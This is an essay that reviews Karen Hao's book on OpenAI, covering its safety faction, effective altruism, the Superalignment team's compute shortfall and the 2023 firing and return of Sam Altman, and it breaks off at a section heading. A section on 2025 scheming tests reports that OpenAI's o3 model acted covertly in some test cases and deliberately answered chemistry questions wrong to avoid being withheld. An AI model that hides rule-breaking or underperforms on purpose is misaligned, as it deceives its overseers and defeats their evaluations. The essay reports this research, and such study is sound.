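# Karen Hao's "Empire of AI" on OpenAI's safety faction, belief in AGI and the firing of Sam Altman

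## The book, its sources and the camps it describes inside OpenAI

*Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI* is a critical history of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, by the American journalist Karen Hao. Penguin Press published it in May 2025. Much of the book follows people far from California, including data workers in Kenya and Colombia and water activists in Chile. It also describes a conflict inside OpenAI, where, in Hao's telling, employees who feared that advanced AI could end humanity fought colleagues who wanted to build it fast. This conflict figures in her accounts of the departure of the researchers who founded the rival company Anthropic and of the board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within five days. Both sides were focused on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines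 as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hao argues that the term's meaning shifts with the audience.

### Hao's access

Hao earned a degree in mechanical engineering at MIT and worked at a San Francisco startup before turning to journalism. She became a senior editor for AI at *MIT Technology Review* and later covered American and Chinese technology companies for *The Wall Street Journal*. In August 2019 she spent three days at OpenAI's office to write a profile for *MIT Technology Review*. The company still presented itself as an idealistic and open research lab, but her article, published in February 2020, described a secretive and competitive place where the need for money was eroding the transparency it had promised. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. Deck's review for *The Nation*, *The True Threat of OpenAI* (2025),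 credits the profile with anticipating the company's commercial turn.

OpenAI did not take part in the book. Hao writes that its communications team invited her to interview employees at headquarters and then rescinded the invitation, and Altman did not give her an interview. OpenAI has not responded to the book, according to a Big Think interview with Hao, and Altman has pointed readers to two other books that he did take part in.

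Hao's book draws on 300 interviews with around 260 people, which is why published counts of her interviews range from about 260 to 300. Hendrix (2025) read her these totals from the book in *Decolonizing the Future*, an interview for the website Tech Policy Press. About 90 of the people were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, and another 40 had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or Scale AI. Hao also used company memos, correspondence and Slack messages. By comparison, the article she and Charlie Warzel wrote about the firing for *The Atlantic* in November 2023 drew on ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*.

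### OpenAI's structure up to 2023

Altman, Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the scientist Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. A nonprofit can accept donations but has no shares to sell, and the founders soon wanted far more compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI models) than donors would pay for. So in 2019 OpenAI added a company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money and give staff equity.

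OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company. Under the terms it announced that year, the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they invested, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the summer of 2019 and agreed in early 2023 to invest more, reportedly $10 billion.

Despite this investment, the nonprofit's directors still controlled the company beneath it. They owed their duty to the mission, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. Under the 2019 terms, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it supplied the cash and the data centres, and employees held equity whose value depended on the company's continued growth. A board that used its legal power against both Microsoft and the employees would have little besides that power to rely on. The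 arrangement lasted until late 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose), still under the nonprofit's control.

### Three clans and a divorce

Hao first divides the staff into three "clans". An unsigned web summary of the book, Intelligibberish's *90 OpenAI Employees Told Her the Truth. Here's What They Said* (2026), gives their names as Exploratory Research, Safety and Startup. The first wanted to advance the science, the second gave priority to preventing catastrophic harm, and the third wanted to build products quickly. Fortune (2024) also reported a division among the staff. It traced OpenAI's troubles in part to a clash between early employees from the AI research and safety communities and the hundreds of newcomers who arrived after ChatGPT's launch at the end of 2022, many of them from product, sales and marketing.

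The Safety clan lost much of its leadership in 2020. Dario Amodei, who had directed research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 they announced Anthropic. Hao calls the break "The Divorce". She reports in her tenth chapter, *Gods and Demons* (2025), that the departing group disagreed with Altman and other executives over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Dario Amodei also thought Altman had not been fully open about the Microsoft deal and habitually told people what they wanted to hear, which they discovered only after they had agreed. Hao adds that Amodei considered this worse than ordinary executive manoeuvring, because someone who behaved that way might one day control a technology that could endanger everyone.

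This is Amodei's account, and the passage includes no response from Altman. Amodei has since run a competitor, Anthropic, which Hao observes presented itself as the principled company and OpenAI as the reckless one. Later evidence supports part of his account. According to Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation drew on Amodei's notes about safety demands in the 2019 Microsoft deal. The notes come from one party to the dispute over Microsoft, but they make it hard to dismiss that dispute as something Anthropic later invented for its marketing.

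### Effective altruism

Hao writes that many members of the Safety clan were early adherents of effective altruism, a movement that began in Britain and tries to calculate how a person can do the most good. Its central tool is expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Hao's example is a 2013 paper by William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, on whether a graduate should work for a charity or get rich and donate. MacAskill supposed that the rich graduate could fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and so do twenty times as much good. He also supposed that half the good the graduate would have done in person would have happened anyway, which doubles the ratio to forty. Hao calls the inputs arbitrary, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the graduate funded one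 worker at a charity only twice as cost-effective, the ratio would be four, even with the same doubling.

The movement also ranks problems, favouring those that are large, tractable and neglected. MacAskill named three that score well: global health, factory farming and existential risks, which could destroy humanity and all the value its future might have held. Rogue AI falls in the last category. An unlikely danger can rank first if it is judged by expected value. A one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths counts as eight thousand deaths, even without including the generations that would never be born.

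Hao emphasizes this feature, describing these as risks that matter "no matter how improbable". But people can also worry about an AI catastrophe because they think it is fairly likely, with a chance of, say, one in ten. Hao's own glossary of the movement's slang includes "p(doom)", a person's estimate of that chance, and people who compare these estimates are arguing about how likely the danger is.

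Hao is more concrete about the movement's funding. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, financed what became Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that followed the movement's priorities. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started a second large fund in early 2022. Hao cites estimates, drawn from Open Philanthropy's data and a member of the movement, that funding for this kind of AI safety research passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. People on online forums urged adherents to take jobs at the leading laboratories. The new recruits enlarged Anthropic and, as Hao puts it, "restocked" the Safety clan at OpenAI. So the safety faction that challenged Altman in 2023 included people who had joined after the Amodeis left.

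FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to twenty-five years for fraud. Many people in the industry stopped calling themselves effective altruists but kept their friendships, vocabulary and worries about AI. Hao judges the movement severely, writing of indoctrination and "cultlike fervor" and calling it the perfect ideology for Silicon Valley. A reader can accept her account of who funded what without accepting these interpretations.

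### Doomers and Boomers

By the time ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, Hao's three clans had given way to two camps. A movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, had grown up in opposition to effective altruism, partly as a joke at its expense. Accelerationists believe that technological progress is good and that people have a moral duty to speed it up. Hao writes that the two groups became "colloquially known as the Doomers and Boomers". Some observers thought Anthropic and OpenAI represented the two movements. Others thought the movements were fighting over OpenAI itself, with the nonprofit on one side and the profit-making arm on the other.

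The pairing is vivid, and Hao's own reporting shows where it fails. Amodei, whom it would place among the Doomers, favoured accelerating the development of AI while holding back its adoption. Altman's colleagues could not agree on where he belonged, and the more charitable of them thought he was trying to represent everybody. The technical work crossed the line too. Hao lists research that began as AI safety projects and went on to bring OpenAI commercial success:

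- scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more compute, data and parameters;
- code generation;
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

Hao reports that many Doomers came to feel that Altman had taken their work and turned it against its purpose. Another, simpler reading is that the safety faction helped build what it feared, for reasons that seemed sound at the time. Hao leans towards something like this at the end of the chapter, where she writes that both camps were "preaching from the same bible", since both treated AGI as close to certain and wanted control of it to stay with people who thought as they did.

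The shared claim to moral authority links OpenAI's office politics to the book's title. In the prologue, which the bookseller Porchlight carries as *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, Hao argues that AI companies resemble Europe's colonial empires because they take resources that are not theirs, exploit labour, and justify both by a civilising purpose and the need to beat rival empires. She grants that they do not practise the same "overt violence and brutality". She also told Hendrix that each company is now its own empire, because each claims to be morally better than the next.

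### The book as a source

Hao's website for *Empire of AI* lists the National Book Critics Circle Award, the Los Angeles Times book award, the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism, a Whiting Award and the Porchlight Business Book Award. The prizes are some evidence of the quality of the reporting and the prose, but juries do not re-interview sources. The Whiting judges praise her for "the literary art of investigative journalism" in their citation on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page.

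Many of the OpenAI insiders are unnamed, so readers cannot tell how close a given source was to an event, or whether that source held a grudge or company shares. Because the company shut Hao out, she may also have heard more from unhappy insiders than from satisfied ones, although she told Hendrix that some of her sources love Altman and some hate him. Where she quotes internal documents, her account depends less on unnamed sources.

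*The Optimist*, a biography of Altman by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, came out in the same week and seems to offer another check on Hao's account. Altman spoke to Hagey. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, reviewed the two books together for *The New York Times*. He found Hao's broader and more critical, and noted that both writers had relied largely on the same sources. Their agreement is therefore limited as proof, since a story that appears in both books may come from a single former executive. Where they agree, it matters more that Hagey could ask Altman about the story. Farrow credited both writers in an April 2026 interview, Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, but said that the specific evidence behind the firing had still not been definitively known.

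In chapter 12, Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed for Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as all the municipality's residents. Google's filing gave a figure of 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. A government document appeared to put the residents' use at about 5.1 million litres a year, which gives a ratio of 1,045. But the document had mislabelled cubic metres as litres. A cubic metre is a thousand litres, so the true ratio is 1.045.

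Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, caught the mistake in November 2025. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, Masley (2025) calculated that the residents' supposed consumption came to 0.2 litres a day each, far less than a person needs to drink to survive. Hao replied to him and had her Chilean collaborator contact the water utility again. In a notice of 17 December, Hao (2025) published the new wording with the arithmetic, took "full responsibility" and conceded that checking whether the document's numbers made sense would have prevented the error. She also corrected a second passage, which had said that AI could "consume" a volume of water that the underlying study reported as withdrawal, most of which returns to its source. Masley commended her for it.

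Hao and Masley still differ over the Chilean figure. Masley had put the overstatement at 4,500-fold, because 169 litres a second was the permitted maximum and he estimated normal use at about a fifth to a quarter of that. Hao kept the maximum but wrote "could use", arguing that there is no agreed discount for a building that has not been built. Molly Taft pointed out in a WIRED article, republished by Undark (2025), that even the corrected number is large for a region in a long drought.

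Hao printed an impossible figure based on a wrong unit in a Chilean document, and she repeated it in her interview with Hendrix. The mistake reflects on her checking, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI employees told her the truth about Altman. Because the figure suited her argument, there is reason to ask for more support when a boardroom detail suits it equally well. Masley could find the mistake because Hao had shown her calculation in an endnote. Outsiders can't check an unnamed employee's memory of a meeting that way and would need documents or other witnesses.

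## Sutskever, the Superalignment team and the portrait of safety as a faith

Much of Hao's evidence for the word "quasi-religious" concerns Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, and most of it comes from colleagues' memories. Sutskever was one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that won much of the field over to neural networks. At OpenAI he spent most of his time making models more capable. By the summer of 2023 he was spending half his time on safety, Hao writes in an adaptation of the book for *The Atlantic*, which Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes at length. Geoffrey Hinton, his former doctoral adviser, and another person familiar with Sutskever's thinking told her that Sutskever had come to believe AGI was imminent.

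People around Sutskever thought he was both a Boomer and a Doomer, more excited and more afraid than they had ever seen him. Fortune (2023) reported that he expected superintelligence, possibly within ten years. Such a system would surpass people rather than equal them, as AGI would.

### The effigy, the chant and the bunker

In their November 2023 article for *The Atlantic*, Hao and Warzel reported that Sutskever had commissioned a wooden effigy from a local artist for an offsite meeting of OpenAI's leaders. It represented an "unaligned" AI, meaning one that does not pursue what its makers intend, and he set it on fire to symbolise the company's commitment to its founding principles. Hao and Warzel attributed the story to two people familiar with the event, who may or may not have been there. The burning was a ritual in the ordinary sense, but the effigy represented a technical failure that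 OpenAI had publicly promised to prevent.

Hao and Warzel reported that Sutskever led employees in the chant "Feel the AGI" at the company's holiday party in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. When Tech Policy Press asked Hao about the anecdote, she connected the phrase with his habit of telling colleagues that they were building a "human-loving" superintelligence that people would love in return and that would bring humanity to "nirvana".

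She also said that Sutskever had believed things with "religious fervor" since he was a student. As an example, she cited a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* that he would do one-handed handstand push-ups when a research idea excited him. The example rather weakens her point, because it suggests that he was just as intense about ordinary research problems long before he worried about the end of the world.

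In their *New Yorker* investigation, Farrow and Marantz give a different history of "Feel the AGI", reporting that Sutskever used it as a warning and that it later became a cheerful slogan. If so, the people chanting it at a party may not have meant what he meant. Hao told Tech Policy Press that everyone at OpenAI felt on top of the world at the time. A crowd celebrating a hit product is weak evidence of what the safety faction believed, since the product's success alarmed many in that faction.

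The bunker story is the best sourced of the three. In the summer of 2023, Sutskever met a group of new researchers and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he answered, adding that nobody would have to go in. One researcher who was in the room described the exchange to Hao, and two other sources confirmed to her that he often mentioned such a bunker.

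Others embellished the story slightly when they retold it. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, called the bunker a "doomsday shelter" and credited the words to "people present". Hao does not report that anyone drew up plans or looked for a site.

Sutskever's reason for the bunker, which Hao prints, was that governments everywhere would badly want a technology that powerful, and the scientists who understood it would need protection. This is a worry about spies and armies, like the one that led the American government to put its atomic scientists behind fences at Los Alamos. A bunker would be little use against a hostile superintelligence, and nothing in the exchange suggests that Sutskever thought otherwise. *The New Yorker* reports that Altman had raised something similar in 2015, so the idea was not unique to Sutskever or the safety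 faction.

The researcher who asked about the bunker told Hao that a group of people, Sutskever among them, thought building AGI would bring about a rapture, which in some Protestant teaching is the moment when God takes believers up to heaven. "Literally, a rapture," the researcher said. This is one colleague's description of what other people believed, and Hao does not quote Sutskever using the word. His talk of nirvana makes the description plausible, but a sceptical listener might choose the word "rapture" to convey how strange the talk sounded.

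Hao witnessed the last item herself. She told Big Think that she had interviewed people whose voices trembled with anxiety as they described AI going rogue within a couple of years and killing them and everyone they loved. She had begun her reporting assuming that talk of salvation and doom was mere rhetoric for gathering power, and these interviews changed her mind. They are good evidence that the fear was sincere, but they don't show whether it came from faith or from calculation, since a person who really expected to die in two years would sound frightened either way.

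### One word for both camps

Hao applies the term "quasi-religious" to more than the safety faction. She told Scientific American, in *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, that quasi-religious movements had grown up around two ideas, that AGI could solve all of humanity's problems and that it could kill everyone. In her interview with Big Think, she applied the term to OpenAI as a whole, saying that Altman seeks to align his employees through a "quasi-religious sense of purpose".

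The word cannot explain why the two camps fell out if it is used this widely. If Altman's allies and his opponents shared a faith, their quarrel must have come from something else, such as how fast to release products or whether they could trust Altman. Hao's reporting on Sutskever supports this. Her sources told her that by mid-2023 he thought Altman's behaviour was making sound safety decisions less likely and was also slowing down research, a delay that a pure Doomer would have welcomed.

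Some people inside the movement accept part of the description. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote in issue 410 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that many people enter AI policy for "fundamentally eschatological reasons", a theological term for matters concerning the end of the world. He added that they mean this literally, because they are convinced that badly designed or badly managed AI could disempower humanity or wipe it out. He uses the term to describe what they believe and leaves open how they came to believe it. Hao's word also implies that they lack adequate grounds for the belief, and that claim needs a separate argument.

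### Does "religious" count against a belief?

Calling a belief religious does not show that it is false. Physicists who warned about nuclear war in the 1940s often used apocalyptic language to describe a real weapon.

Hao's best answer is that her objection goes beyond tone. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she said that she constantly asks Boomers and Doomers to explain exactly how AGI would lead to the outcome they expect, and that they cannot. One researcher, a self-described Boomer, told her that after AGI "everything becomes perfect". When she asked how it would feed people without food, he was not sure, but thought it might give the middle class more opportunities. Pressed again, he said that AGI would create trillions of dollars of value and "we can just give them cash payouts". Hao asked who would be paying, and through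 what institution, and by her account the logic did not hold up.

She then summarised what Doomers had told her:

1. Human intelligence is entirely a matter of computation, so enough data and computing power will eventually reproduce it.
2. People learn from one another slowly because they communicate badly. Digital minds could share what they know perfectly, and so would improve much faster.
3. No species has ever ruled over one superior to it, so AI would end up ruling people and might decide to get rid of them.

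Hao offers this as another case of belief replacing explanation, but it is an argument with stated premises that a critic can challenge. The first premise is a disputed position in the philosophy of mind. The third depends on a loose analogy with animals and does not explain why a more capable system would want to get rid of anyone. The optimist, who had not thought about distribution at all, does much worse on Hao's test than the pessimists do.

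Her remarks on how these beliefs spread are more persuasive. She told Big Think that she had followed some OpenAI employees for years and watched their views change dramatically after they joined. She said they lived in echo chambers, where every clever and respected person they spoke to held the same convictions. To an outsider, agreement among able researchers is much weaker evidence if most of them picked up the belief from one another than if each reached it alone. This applies to confident promises of abundance as well as to high estimates of p(doom).

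Another mark of dogma is that believers do not revise it when events go against them, and Hao's evidence on this is mixed. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of the harm it might do, and many outside experts dismissed the warning as a publicity stunt. Hao now thinks this was the first clash between the two camps. The Doomers were leading the project and wanted to advance quickly while releasing nothing, to gain time to make the model safer. After an open-source version appeared and no catastrophe followed, she says, both sides began to change their minds a little. But she also says that when the public grew more sceptical after GPT-5 came out in 2025, OpenAI's developers "doubled down" and became more impervious to criticism.

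The technical writer Tom Johnson raises a different objection in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*. Johnson admires the reporting but has the impression that Hao does not take the possibility of AGI seriously, and he finds her account of the struggles at OpenAI somewhat one-sided as a result. The criticism is partly fair, because a writer who is sure that a danger is imaginary will tend to explain the fear of it psychologically. The word "religious" describes quite well how some people at OpenAI spoke and behaved, but it is less useful for understanding what the safety faction did at work, where its main demand was for computer chips.

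### The promise of 20%

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Its job was to find ways to control systems smarter than people, a problem OpenAI said it had no solution to. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Hao's chapter on the two camps, *Gods and Demons*, does not mention the Superalignment team and ends before the summer of 2023. Her portrait of Sutskever in *The Atlantic* covers the relevant months but focuses on his state of mind. The detailed evidence about the team's compute comes from other reporters.

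The first of them was Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI gave the team a much smaller share of its regular compute budget, which it reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

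Murati's part in this complicates the picture of two camps. Hetzner and Ivanova write that the book attributes much of the attempt to remove Altman that November to Murati and Sutskever jointly. If Kahn's sources are right, Murati had helped decide not to give Sutskever's team chips.

Four people later told Farrow and Marantz that the team had received between 1 and 2% of the company's compute, a range that also appears in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of their investigation. OpenAI denied it. If their figures are right, the team received between a twentieth and a tenth of what the company had promised.

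That calculation treats both percentages as shares of the same total, which they may not be. The pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The 1 to 2% appears to be a share of what the company had while the team was working, and OpenAI was acquiring chips quickly. If its total had doubled by early 2024, 1 to 2% of the new total would equal 2 to 4% of the old one, and the gap would shrink to a factor of five to ten.

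The timetable was unclear as well. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would spread the 20% over the four years, and gave several possible readings. They make a large difference, even if both percentages do have the same base:

| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | Shortfall if the team got 1 to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% | Ten- to twentyfold |
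| 5% a year for four years | 5% | Two-and-a-half- to fivefold |
| 1 or 2% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 or 2% | Little or none until the fourth year |

On the last reading, OpenAI could say it was roughly on schedule, but it dissolved the team after ten months, long before the fourth year. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that the commitment was to safety work across the whole company. People close to OpenAI had generally understood it as a pledge to the Superalignment team, which was the subject of the announcement. To check Altman's version, an outsider would need to know what the company counts as safety work and how much compute each part of it uses.

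The exact size of the shortfall is therefore uncertain. The evidence that it was large is much stronger, because Kahn's six sources and the four in *The New Yorker* agree, though some of them may be the same people. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their equity. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Disappointed members of a team may exaggerate how badly it fared, but these people took a financial risk by talking.

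### The end of the team

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. The weak model stood in for future human overseers, who would have to direct systems more capable than themselves. The experiments used existing machines to study a problem about machines that did not yet exist, and other laboratories could repeat them, so it is hard to see anything devotional in the work. One of Kahn's sources said the team had more ambitious ideas but lacked the compute to try them.

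Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's shortage of chips grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and then regretted it, never came back to work and no longer helped direct the team. He had been its only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments about chips. Another source, however, said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If the shortage began before November 2023, it cannot have been a punishment for Sutskever's vote that month.

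OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point", as Fortune (2024) reported. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups.

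Leike joined Anthropic that month to continue the same line of research. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only intended product is superintelligence, the technology he had been warning about. Fortune (2024) reported that by late August at least eight more researchers who worked on the safety of future AGI had resigned from OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman. The names came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague who had quit because he lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. The list does not establish that all eight left for the same reason.

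Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in their reply but described a different approach to safety. They wanted to test the models OpenAI was developing rigorously, with a tight feedback loop between the results and the company's next steps. They put much less weight on theoretical methods for controlling more powerful systems that might come later. This position is defensible, since researchers learn a great deal from systems they can examine, but it also suited a company with products to ship.

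### Tests for hidden misbehaviour

In 2025 OpenAI's own testing gave some support to the people who had left. That September the company and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, which describes experiments on covert actions, in which a model breaks a rule or withholds information and hides the fact. OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13% of the test cases. In one test it found documents indicating that its developers would not release a model that did too well in chemistry, and deliberately got some answers wrong. After the researchers trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4%.

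The safety faction had said that a badly aligned system would deceive people, and the company itself published the finding that a model had done so. The faction's basic worry is therefore hard to treat as a matter of faith. However, the researchers had designed the situations to provoke deception, and a model that deliberately does badly on a chemistry test is a long way from one that kills everybody. The results offer little support to those who expected to die within a couple of years.

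Altman and Brockman could also claim some credit. They had argued for testing current models rigorously, and OpenAI tested one, disliked the results and held it back. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. But this method works only if people can recognise a model's bad behaviour, and the Superalignment team had been preparing for models whose work people could no longer judge.

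## The firing and return of Sam Altman, checked against later testimony

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to fire Sam Altman, and he had his job back within five days. At first Hao could report only the sequence of events. When Tech Policy Press asked her that month whether the reason was still unknown, she replied, "We have no idea, absolutely no idea." She could not say whether Sutskever had led the move or just delivered the message. By May 2025 she had an explanation, drawn from interviews and internal documents. A year later, several people in her account testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission.

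### Two executives and a set of memos

Hao's account starts with Sutskever and Murati. According to the *Atlantic* adaptation of her book, which Slashdot quotes, Sutskever told three fellow directors that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Murati also had doubts about Altman, according to Fortune (2025), which cites Hao's article.

In court, Sutskever confirmed Hao's account of his role. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". He also testified that he had written it up at the board's request. Such behaviour, he told the court, was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among those goals. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*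 (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) adds that Sutskever's memo described a loss of trust and productivity. Hao's unnamed sources had told her much the same, saying that Sutskever thought Altman was harming both the research and the safety decisions.

Sutskever now runs a competitor, which gives him a reason to think badly of Altman. But he told the court that he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he could lose a lot of money by damaging the company.

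Published accounts differ on how long Sutskever's memos were. He said in a deposition that his document ran to 52 pages, while Farrow and Marantz describe about seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel records and commentary. Sutskever wrote separate memos on Altman and Brockman, so the 52 pages are most likely the Altman memo alone and the seventy or so are everything he sent. Nobody has published the full set, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

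Sutskever said in his deposition that most of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Murati, so the memo and her testimony are not independent evidence.

Murati's testimony fits Hao's account less well. In the recorded deposition that the jury saw, she complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said he had set executives against one another and undermined her, but also that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever, by contrast, testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

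Both statements could be true. Murati may have talked about removing Altman for months and then backed away when she saw what it would do to the company, which she told the court was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She may also now prefer to be seen as a critic rather than a plotter. There is strong evidence that she complained about Altman and supplied material against him, but much weaker evidence that she shares much of the responsibility for the firing, as Hetzner and Ivanova concluded from the book.

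### What the directors found for themselves

Hao reports that the directors had caught Altman being less than forthcoming before Sutskever came to them. One instance involved a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that was supposed to review models before release. She mentions it in a single clause in the *Atlantic* adaptation. Keach Hagey, in her biography of Altman, and later Farrow and Marantz describe three episodes involving the panel.

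In late 2022 Altman assured the directors that the panel had approved several contested features of GPT-4, the model OpenAI was preparing to release. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, asked for the paperwork and found that this was untrue. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, summarises Hagey's version, in which the panel had approved one of three features. This is the best supported of the episodes, because Toner could check Altman's claim against a written record.

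Microsoft also gave people in India access to an early version of GPT-4 before the panel had signed off. Hagey describes this as a test, while Farrow and Marantz call it a release, but either way Microsoft broke the rule. The complaint against Altman was that he had briefed the directors without mentioning it, and they learned of it from an employee. Hao probably had this breach in mind.

The last episode concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper model that OpenAI announced eleven days before the firing. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the panel. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth. In Hagey's account, the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon, was confused about where Altman had got that impression. Altman might have misunderstood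 his lawyers, and Murati could testify only to what she believed about his honesty. Her answer also doesn't establish whether the model was released without review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged in court that it was, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume so. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinion applies only if the facts Molo gave him were accurate.

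Other discoveries had little to do with testing models. Hagey reports that the directors were surprised to learn that Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies. Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness, but Toner had made the same complaint two years earlier.

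In October 2023, Toner published a co-written paper that treated Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She said in 2024 that Altman had responded by lying to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune, 2024). By her account, the directors were already discussing whether to fire him, and the episode further damaged their trust in him. The directors had direct knowledge of this episode because they could compare what Altman had told each of them.

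### Five days in November

By Hagey's account, the directors voted on Thursday 16 November. At about noon the next day, Altman joined a scheduled video call with Sutskever from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he had gone for the Formula One race. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the three independent directors were also on the call: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. The directors dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave Microsoft about a minute's notice. They also made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours.

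Employees heard the news at almost the same time as the public. Hao describes how they speculated about the reason, with rumours including that Altman was running for office or that a personal scandal was about to break. At an all-staff meeting, Sutskever and Murati gave no substantive answers. One reason for the silence, according to Hagey, was that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati, whom they were counting on to keep the company calm.

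Murati instead joined the executives who were demanding proof, and she kept in touch with Altman. When he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

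On Monday more than 500 employees signed a letter threatening to take up the offer unless the whole board resigned. Fortune (2023) reported that they accused the directors of failing to produce evidence of wrongdoing and of being willing to destroy the company. Soon more than 700 of the roughly 770 staff had signed, including Murati and Sutskever.

Hao writes that Sutskever's resolve "immediately started to crack" once OpenAI seemed likely to fall apart, and that he pleaded with the other directors to reconsider. His testimony supports her account of his motive, since he said he backed Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not changed his mind about his memos, and in 2026 he repeated their main charges under oath.

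Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would come back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him.

### Hao's two explanations

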